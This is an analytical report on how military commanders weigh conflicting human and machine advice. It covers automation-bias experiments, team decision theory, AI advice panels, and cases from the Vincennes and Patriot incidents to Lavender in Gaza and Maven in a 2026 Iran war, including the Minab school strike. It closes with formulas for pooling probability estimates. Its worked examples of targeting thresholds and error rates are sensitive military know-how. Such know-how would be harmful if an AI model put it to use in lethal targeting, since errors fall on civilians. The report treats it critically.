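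Given what they knew, the cadets were sensible to favour the better-tested adviser, since commanders should consider evidence of reliability. But doing so could not help them in this experiment, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, regardless of how they described the adviser. The experiment therefore could not show whether considering such evidence improves decisions.

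The researchers measured automation bias in the easier trials, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials (20 out of 516), and the public did so in 9 per cent (143 out of 1,592). When the researchers counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

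The cadets seem to have been more selective than the public about when to switch answers, and not just more reluctant to switch. Reluctance alone could produce a low rate of automation bias, since a person who never changes an answer can never be misled. If half of the advice was correct, as the design implies, cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, while the public switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. The cadets' 29 could easily be off by ten or more, because it depends on the exact split between right and wrong advice.

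The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that both groups were more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the 516 trials are close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, so they almost certainly include the many rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at first, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Since only about half of the advice was correct, the highest possible score was about 50 per cent. A score of 44 or 45 per cent therefore shows little more than that people seldom changed their answers. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

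The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of the claim that it is more accurate than people. But when the advice was wrong, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would be misled. The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The public had also taken part before AI chatbots came into wide use. The researchers argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft from a picture does not depend on technical knowledge, but people's attitudes to machine advice may well have changed since then.

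The experiment also tested cadets rather than commanders. The cadets had no staff, no responsibility for lives and only a few seconds for each aircraft. An experienced officer might be better at spotting bad advice, or might be less willing to change a first opinion. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, and with mid- and late-career officers.

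### Leaders with specialised staffs

The cadets had one adviser at a time and could see the same picture as the adviser. A commander has several advisers, each knowing things the others don't. Ilgen, Major and colleagues developed a mathematical description of this situation for the US Office of Naval Research in *Decision Making in Teams*. They started from a model in which an individual reaches a judgment by weighing each piece of information. In a staff, the officers weigh the information and the leader weighs the officers' recommendations.

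Learning to weigh advice well is hard. In a 1986 laboratory experiment by Brehmer and Hagafors, leaders had difficulty learning to make good decisions from recommendations that the experimenters had made up and attributed to three subordinates. If one subordinate was less reliable than the others, leaders went on to make too little use of the information in that subordinate's field, even when they could see it for themselves. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a commander who distrusts the logistics officer and therefore pays too little attention to fuel readings.

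*Team Interactive Decision Exercise for Teams Incorporating Distributed Expertise (TIDE2)* (Hollenbeck, Sego and colleagues, 1991) presents a four-person computer simulation for studying whole teams. In its naval version, one person plays the leader on an aircraft carrier, and the others play subordinates at a coastal air defence station, on a cruiser and in a surveillance aircraft. When an unidentified aircraft appears, the team judges the threat from nine facts about it, including its speed, altitude and direction. Each subordinate can measure only five of these and has to ask teammates for the rest. All three send the leader a judgment of the threat, the leader decides for the team, and the program then shows how good the decision was.

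Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995), in *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making*, proposed and tested a theory of what makes such teams accurate. It has three main elements at the level of the team:

- Team informity is how much of the relevant information the members have.
- Staff validity is how accurate the members' recommendations are.
- Hierarchical sensitivity is how well the leader weights each member's recommendation.

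Hierarchical sensitivity is the element that depends most directly on the leader. After a team has made many decisions, a researcher can measure it by calculating how much weight the leader in effect gave each member and comparing this with the weights that would have come closest to the correct answers. Suppose the best weights are 0.6 for the cruiser and 0.2 for each of the two others, but the leader weights all three equally. If the cruiser rates an aircraft's threat at 7 and the others rate it at 3, the best combined rating is 5.4. The leader arrives at about 4.3, underrating the threat even though the best-placed member gave a good warning.

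*Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1998) tested the multilevel theory again on a simulated naval command-and-control task, with 380 people in 95 teams of four. The elements of the theory accounted for more than half of the variation in the teams' accuracy. *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* later reduced the theory to two elements, the predictive value of the members' recommendations and the quality of the leader's weighting. Leaving out how well informed the members are may lose little, since a badly informed member usually gives inaccurate advice. But the test of the shorter version used a computer model of a team, not real people.

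The theory helps distinguish failures that look identical from outside. A team that misjudges an aircraft may need another sensor, better-trained officers or a leader who listens to different people. The same distinctions apply to a machine adviser. A program that labels vehicles from drone video may be very accurate in general but have no information about an agreement to let refugees use the road tonight.

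The leader's task was much easier in the simulations than it is in war. Everyone had learned the rules for judging threat, and the leader found out after every decision whether it had been right. A commander in the field may never learn what was in a convoy. An update can also change the software's accuracy overnight, and the weight that a commander has spent several months learning to give it may then be wrong.

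### Panels of machine advisers

A staff officer who consults several models on GenAI.mil has, in effect, a panel of machine advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use several machine opinions. The 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, did civilian tasks, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each person judged 50 cases, answering before and after seeing the advice. In the main experiment, 260 participants received advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each with a short explanation. Every adviser was right in exactly 70 per cent of the cases, while the participants' first answers were right in 64 per cent.

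With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71 to 74 per cent on the income task and from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Participants responded strongly to unanimous advice, whether or not it was right. In the income task, when all three machines contradicted a participant's answer, the participant switched 90 per cent of the time if the original answer was wrong and 79 per cent of the time if it was correct. When the machines split two to one, these rates fell to 46 and 40 per cent. Participants thus responded mainly to the number of machines on each side and had little ability to tell good advice from bad. They still gained overall from following unanimous panels, because those panels were more accurate than the participants.

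In panels of five, even one dissenter affected how often participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer. The table gives the share of cases in which they switched.

| Division of the panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

The drop from 5–0 to 4–1 was statistically significant for reoffending and dating but not for income. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a dissenting opinion relieves the pressure to conform, and they recommend that software present minority views. That would guard against blind agreement, but it could also lead people to reject good advice. In the reoffending task, one dissenter reduced the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 68 to 35 per cent, and did not make them significantly better at keeping their own correct answers. A dissenting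 machine gives a commander reason to look at the evidence again. If there is no time to do that, the dissent may only make the commander less willing to follow a correct majority.

When the panel split three to two, its advice did not improve accuracy in any task, and participants became significantly less confident in two tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and the effort of sorting through conflicting opinions, and some participants complained that they were confused when the machines disagreed. But a narrow majority is also weak evidence, so people who disregarded it may have acted sensibly.

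A second experiment, with the remaining 88 participants, gave the three machines human faces, names and a conversational tone. One participant found an adviser called William "a bit pushy", but these changes had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice.

The experiment does not show how officers would treat a panel of military models, because officers would have more at stake and might know which model had done well before. The panels' agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because all the advisers in a given task came from a single machine-learning system trained on the same 500 examples. A gap in those examples could make all five wrong at once. The participants saw only five separate advisers, each with its own explanation.

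## What has happened when commanders used machine advice in war?

Wartime cases lack the controls of an experiment, but the people in them had far more at stake than the cadets or crowdworkers who take part in studies. The important details in each case are who advised what, who disagreed and whose view prevailed. Two older cases, from 1988 and 2003, seem to support opposite conclusions about trusting machines.

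### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their height, speed and identification signals.

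Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as if to attack, and that it was sending a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily from take-off and sent only a civilian code. The operator may have picked up the military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

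One officer on the Vincennes warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that it was not a threat. But the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of a possible threat, and he acted on the reports that it was a descending fighter.

According to the Navy's findings, Aegis had the aircraft's correct height and code but did not label it as civilian. The crew had to work that out from the displays, and under stress some of them passed on wrong values. The captain never had a clear choice between the machine's view and the crew's, because most of the machine's data reached him through the crew. So the crew did override correct data, but probably without realising it. This is a narrower conclusion than that of Kahn and colleagues, who describe a rejected identification.

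### The Patriot incidents

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, and its software classifies the objects its radar detects. The software had wrongly classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew acted on that classification.

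A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the jet's identification transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily compare the software's label with what other units saw. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

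On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, which happened between these two, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 review of the Patriot's performance that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

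With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even very accurate software can give misleading warnings. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be about friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the software misjudged one sortie in 10,000 would trust those warnings far too much.

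Always trusting the machine would have saved the airliner but not the Tornado. Always preferring human judgment would not have helped the Tornado much either, because the Patriot crew had almost no other information. The Vincennes crew could have reread the airliner's correct height on their screens. The Patriot crew had a minute and poor communications, and it is doubtful that they could have known better, so the Tornado case is a weaker example of automation bias than it first appears. The Army, however, could have considered how rarely a warning would be genuine when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

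### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In the Vincennes and Patriot cases, crews judged one aircraft at a time. The Israeli military used systems in Gaza to help produce long lists of targets. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender searched data on Gaza's residents for people likely to belong to armed groups.

The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the first detailed account of Lavender in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample found about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying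 that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting shifted attention from the reviewers to their commanders. Relying on a 2024 article by Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They say the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

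A commander who sets such a level decides in advance how much weight to give the machine in thousands of cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gives 1,000 people a score above 0.9, and 95 per cent of them are fighters. Another 2,000 people score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 75 per cent of them are fighters. If the commander accepts only scores above 0.9, the list has 1,000 names and 50 mistakes. Lowering the level to 0.7 increases the list to 3,000 names and 550 mistakes, although the software has not changed. Any system that ranks people by how suspicious they look involves a similar choice.

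The two accounts differ on how long people spent reviewing each target, but an army can both set a low confidence threshold and review the results hastily. Careful reviewers can remove some of the mistakes if they have evidence beyond the score. Reviewers with only 20 seconds per target will miss nearly all of the mistakes that the commander's threshold lets through. A 10 per cent error rate across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

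It is also hard to tell whether an analyst who doubted a name disagreed with the software or with a commander who had already decided to accept such doubtful names. Better software would not have settled a disagreement with the commander.

### Maven before the war on Iran

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System in exercises for several years before the war on Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people using Maven in these exercises performed comparably to the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They describe this as a hundredfold reduction in the time needed, but their figures show a hundredfold reduction in people. They are also comparing exercises with a war, and exercises seldom reproduce all the confusion and deception of war.

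Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their time moving information from one system to another, which software can do without loss. Others may have known a particular town or noticed that a report looked old. A smaller cell has fewer people who can raise objections based on such details, so it may lose some useful disagreement.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old, and the software has probably improved since, so they are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited in Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The armed forces therefore adopted Maven when it was much less accurate than their own analysts, presumably because it was so much faster.

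### Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. At a Palantir conference in March, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the software's role. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven displayed targets and the units that could strike them, and also generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

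A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target could have taken longer than that, because many people can work at once and planners had prepared lists before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence and make sure that targets were legitimate.

Feldstein also argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. If Feldstein is right, commanders received plenty of advice on what they could hit but too little on whether hitting it would achieve their aims, which even perfect target identification could not have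 told them.

### What is established about the Minab school

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

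There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the attack. Munitions experts found that fragments at the site were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission asked American officials for information but received no reply.

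The building's site had once been part of a base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military, according to The New York Times (2026). The Washington Post (2026) analyzed satellite images and found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. By the time of the attack, evidence of the building's change in use had been public for about nine years.

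The Pentagon has not released its own explanation. It gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper described the investigation on 19 May as "coming to an end", but the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. President Trump has called the attack a mistake but has suggested that a conclusive report may be impossible. Nearly everything known so far about why the school was a target comes from anonymous officials speaking to reporters.

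### Who advised what before the strike

Most of these officials agree that American intelligence still listed the school as a military site. They disagree about why nobody corrected the record.

An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In this account, the failure came from a missed note and computer systems that did not exchange information. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a July letter to the defence secretary that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the military kept revalidating the school as a target (Kaine, 2026). The people who approved targets overruled a human adviser who was right only if they read the note and kept the school on the list. If the note never reached them, the failure lay in the system that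 should have delivered it.

Commanders also reportedly ignored warnings from software. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. As far as the reports show, the warnings did not identify the building as a school, but they gave commanders a reason to take another look at satellite images, which could have revealed the playground.

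Another account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes. People involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

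The reports that staff ignored the software's warnings and the reports that they trusted it too much may both be right. Staff could have dismissed its alerts about old data while accepting its recommendation, which was based on the same data. Both choices would have kept more targets on the list. If so, pressure to find targets quickly would explain the staff's behaviour better than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines.

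Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and describes the initial rush to blame AI as mistaken. If Maven correctly passed on a wrong label from a military database, the software may have worked as its makers intended. Staff could still have relied on it too much, especially if they took its recommendation as fresh confirmation that the building was military.

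The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. Earlier reports, repeated by The Decoder, described Claude as part of Maven and credited it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The recommendation may therefore have come from another part of Maven, such as a search of existing target lists.

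David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the strike. That is probably true, but we would still need to know how much that person knew and how carefully they checked. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control when machines leave people so little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

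### What public records do not show

The well-known cases are a very biased sample of what happens when people and machines disagree, so they don't show how often commanders overrule machines or officers, or how often they are right to do so. Official inquiries usually follow disasters. Nobody has a reason to investigate when an officer rejects a machine's false target, because nothing happens, and if the officer rejects a real one, the enemy survives and the mistake may never come to light.

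The public figures for Iran give the number of targets that forces struck, but not the number that Maven proposed and people refused. Accounts of Lavender and of Ukraine's systems also omit how many proposals people refused. Kahn and colleagues note that Ukrainian forces use programs such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and get recommendations, but they give no figures on how often commanders followed those recommendations.

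Even a count of refusals would not show whether commanders had judged well. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and commanders reject 100. If they choose at random, they stop about 10 wrong strikes and give up 90 good targets. If they can spot most of the errors, they might stop 80 wrong strikes and give up 20 good targets. They reject 10 per cent of the proposals in both cases, but 90 wrong strikes go ahead in the first and 20 in the second.

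To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out afterwards which targets were genuine, including those that commanders spared. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that this kind of checking matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

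The armed forces did not carry out all their usual checks after Minab. Analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, according to Cohen's sources. The third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, even though the information might have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes in the strikes they were still ordering.

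The public knows as little about how commanders treat dissent from their own officers. In his letter, Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2019 warning was an exception or commanders regularly miss or reject such advice. The Vincennes case is better understood because Aegis recorded its data, and investigators published a comparison of that data with what the crew told the captain. The Pentagon has published no comparable account of what Maven's data showed and what the analysts and commanders knew about the school in Minab.

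## How should conflicting estimates of a fact be combined?

An analyst's note and a military database reportedly pointed to different answers about whether the building in Minab was still a military site. A commander who receives conflicting answers has to turn them into one probability, and the standard formulas for doing this can give very different results. When President Obama's advisers disagreed in 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, four estimates could have produced a probability of 69 per cent or 99 per cent, depending on the formula. Most of the theory comes from work on juries and forecasting, and nearly all the tests below took place outside the armed forces.

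### Majority vote

The simplest method is to ask each adviser for a yes or a no and take the more common answer. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is a good idea. Suppose there are n advisers, where n is an odd number. Each is right with the same probability p, and one adviser's error tells you nothing about whether another has erred. Then:

P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n+1)/2 to n, of [n! / (k! (n−k)!)] × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k)

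If three officers judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right in 34 per cent of cases and exactly two in 44 per cent, so the majority is right in 78 per cent. With five such officers the figure is 84 per cent, and with eleven it is 92 per cent. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Larger groups do worse if each adviser is right less than half the time.

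The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that a group of advisers can be wrong however large it is, because their errors are almost always related. Officers who never speak to each other and vote in secret can still make the same mistake if they have read the same misleading report, learned the same methods or worked in the same heat.

The theorem needs advisers who are both independent and competent in the same set of cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that real problems rarely meet both requirements. Officers' errors may be unrelated if we consider only cases with the same shared conditions, such as convoys filmed through cloud. But an officer who is right 70 per cent of the time overall may be right only 40 per cent under cloud, and a majority of five such officers would be right only 32 per cent of the time.

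A majority vote also ignores differences in accuracy. Suppose a commander follows the majority among a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time and two officers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Even if all their errors are unrelated, the majority is right only 87 per cent of the time, so the commander would do better to follow the machine alone.

### Weights for advisers of known accuracy

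The best weight for each adviser follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4.

Suppose an adviser identifies a convoy correctly with probability p, whether it is military or civilian. The adviser will judge a military convoy to be military with probability p, and a civilian one to be military with probability 1−p. That judgment is therefore p/(1−p) times as likely if the convoy is military, so by Bayes' rule the commander multiplies the earlier odds that it is military by this factor. If the adviser judges the convoy to be civilian, the commander divides the odds by the same factor. If there are several independent advisers, the commander can apply one factor for each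 in turn.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of military = prior log-odds + sum of s × ln(p/(1−p))

Here s is +1 for an adviser who says "military" and −1 for one who says "civilian". An independent adviser who is right with probability p therefore has a weight of ln(p/(1−p)). This weight is 0 for an adviser who is right half the time, 0.85 at 70 per cent accuracy, 1.39 at 80 per cent and 2.20 at 90 per cent.

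Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other way of combining yes-or-no answers makes fewer errors than the weighted vote if the advisers are independent, their accuracies are known and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof by showing that the weighted vote chooses the more probable conclusion for every possible pattern of answers. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates the result for groups of experts in general.

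In the convoy example, suppose the machine classifies the convoy as military, two officers judge it civilian, and the prior odds are even. If the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, its report multiplies the odds that the convoy is military by 4, and each officer's report divides them by 7/3. The odds become 36/49, which is a 42 per cent chance that the convoy is military. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, its report multiplies the odds by 9, and the probability is 62 per cent. The officers' combined advice outweighs the machine's until the machine's accuracy passes about 84 per cent.

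With three officers and the 80 per cent machine, applying the weights means following the machine unless all three officers disagree with it. A commander could remember this rule, which is right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the machine alone and 78 per cent for a majority of the officers.

A less accurate adviser can be useful even if their advice never changes which answer is more likely. If two officers both disagree with a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, its label is still more likely to be right than wrong, but the probability that it is right falls to 62 per cent. If both agree with it, the probability rises to 98 per cent. A commander deciding whether to open fire needs to know which probability applies.

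### Averaging probabilities

An adviser who gives a probability provides more information than one who says yes or no. The usual way to combine probabilities is a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1

Averaging is simple, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) notes that it often does better than more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) says averaging can be defended as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as the best way to use the group's evidence.

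Averaging can lose most of what each adviser has ruled out, as an example adapted from Neyman shows. A missile launcher is in one of three barns. A patrol has searched the first barn and found nothing, so it gives that barn almost no chance and each of the others about 50 per cent. A drone crew has done the same with the second barn. The launcher is almost certainly in the third barn, but the average gives that barn only about 50 per cent.

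When people combine estimates in their heads, they may also give a machine's estimate very little weight. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) studied an eight-month geopolitical forecasting tournament, not a military exercise, in which only some participants saw machine forecasts. By comparing the two groups, the researchers inferred that people gave their own view an average weight of 0.86 and the machine's 0.14. Only the best forecasters relied on the machine more when it could be expected to do well.

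### Averaging log-odds

A commander can instead average the advisers' log-odds and convert the result back into a probability:

ln(P/(1−P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ)), with weights that add up to 1

Averaging log-odds gives more weight to near-certainty than averaging probabilities does. If one adviser says 50 per cent and another says 99 per cent, the average probability is about 75 per cent, while averaging log-odds gives 91 per cent. In the example of the barns, the equivalent method for three possibilities gives the third barn about 95 per cent. Neyman cites 2014 work by Satopää and others that found that averaging log-odds typically does better than averaging probabilities on real forecasts.

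Combining estimates as log-odds also keeps the timing of new information from affecting the result. If a new report reaches everyone, the advisers can revise their estimates before the commander combines them, or the commander can combine the estimates first and then revise the result. Both orders give the same answer with log-odds, but they may not with averaged probabilities. Dietrich and List point out that when the answers differ, somebody could sway the group by choosing when to release a report.

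Averaging log-odds can let one very confident adviser dominate the result. If a machine reports 99.9 per cent and three officers each say 40 per cent, averaging probabilities gives 55 per cent and averaging log-odds gives 81 per cent. An adviser who claims complete certainty overrides everyone else, because the log-odds are infinite. Before using this method with software that routinely reports 99.9 per cent, a staff should find out how often such reports are wrong.

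### Adding separate evidence

An average always lies between the lowest and the highest estimate, so averaging can be a serious mistake when each adviser knows something the others don't. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing large quantities of arms and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that both analysts would presumably have given higher figures if each had also known what the other knew.

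If the two discoveries are independent evidence, the right method is to add up how far each one moved the log-odds:

ln(P/(1−P)) = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + … + (Lₙ − L₀)

L₀ is the log-odds that everyone started from, and L₁ to Lₙ are the advisers' log-odds afterwards. The formula subtracts L₀ each time because every adviser's estimate already includes it. For the two analysts, the formula gives 84 per cent, more than twice the higher of their two estimates.

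The combined probability depends as much on the analysts' starting point as on their estimates. If both had started from even odds, 30 and 40 per cent would mean that each had found evidence against an attack, and the combined probability would be 22 per cent. A commander who hears only the two estimates cannot tell these cases apart, so advisers should also state what they believed before they saw their own evidence.

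A commander has to know what the advisers saw, because their estimates alone don't determine the right combined estimate. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows this with a coin example. A basket contains a normal coin and a coin with two heads. Somebody picks one at random, flips it and gets heads, which makes the probability that it is the two-headed coin 2/3. If two forecasters saw that same flip, both say 2/3, and the right combined estimate is also 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the coin and both flips were heads, each forecaster still says 2/3, but the right combined estimate is 4/5 because the coin came up heads twice.

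Even separate observations may not justify adding the evidence in full. In Neyman's version, a single coin has an unknown bias, and the forecasters must predict tomorrow's flip. Each forecaster again sees a different flip land heads and says 2/3, but the right combined answer is 3/4. Both flips are evidence about the coin's bias, but they leave the outcome of tomorrow's flip uncertain. Similarly, two sightings of loaded trucks may both be good evidence that an army can attack without settling whether it will.

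### Pushing the average towards certainty

Real advisers usually share some evidence and hold some separately, so the best answer lies somewhere between averaging and adding. Forecasters often deal with this by averaging first and then moving the result closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula:

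t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1−p)^a)

The formula multiplies the log-odds of the average estimate by a factor, a. If a is 1, the average does not change. If a is 2.5, an illustrative value, an average of 70 per cent becomes 89 per cent.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why averages of probability estimates tend to be too cautious. First, random error near the ends of the scale has more room in one direction. Someone who ought to say 99 per cent can go only one point too high but many points too low. Second, people sensibly moderate their estimates because they know they are missing information, but the group as a whole is missing less. Satopää and colleagues cite a proof that the average of forecasters' probabilities is underconfident even if every forecaster is well calibrated.

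The right value of *a* depends mainly on how much the advisers' evidence overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast needs little extremizing when the forecasters work closely together, and a lot when the forecasts come from widely different sources. So a commander should hardly adjust the average estimate of officers who have been briefing each other all morning, but could adjust it more when the estimates come from an image analyst and an informant on the ground. In geopolitical forecasting, the 2014 work that Neyman cites got good results by doubling the average log-odds.

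*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that this gives forecasters an extra number to choose freely. A value that worked on last year's questions may not work on next year's, and Baron and colleagues themselves found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. It would be unwise to use a value from a civilian tournament in targeting.

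The formula also pushes estimates away from 50 per cent, which is wrong if the advisers started from a different estimate. In the example of the two analysts, averaging log-odds gives 35 per cent, and a factor of 2.5 would reduce this to 17 per cent, even though both analysts had found evidence that an attack was more likely. The commander should instead push the average away from their shared starting point of 5 per cent.

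### The Abbottabad estimates

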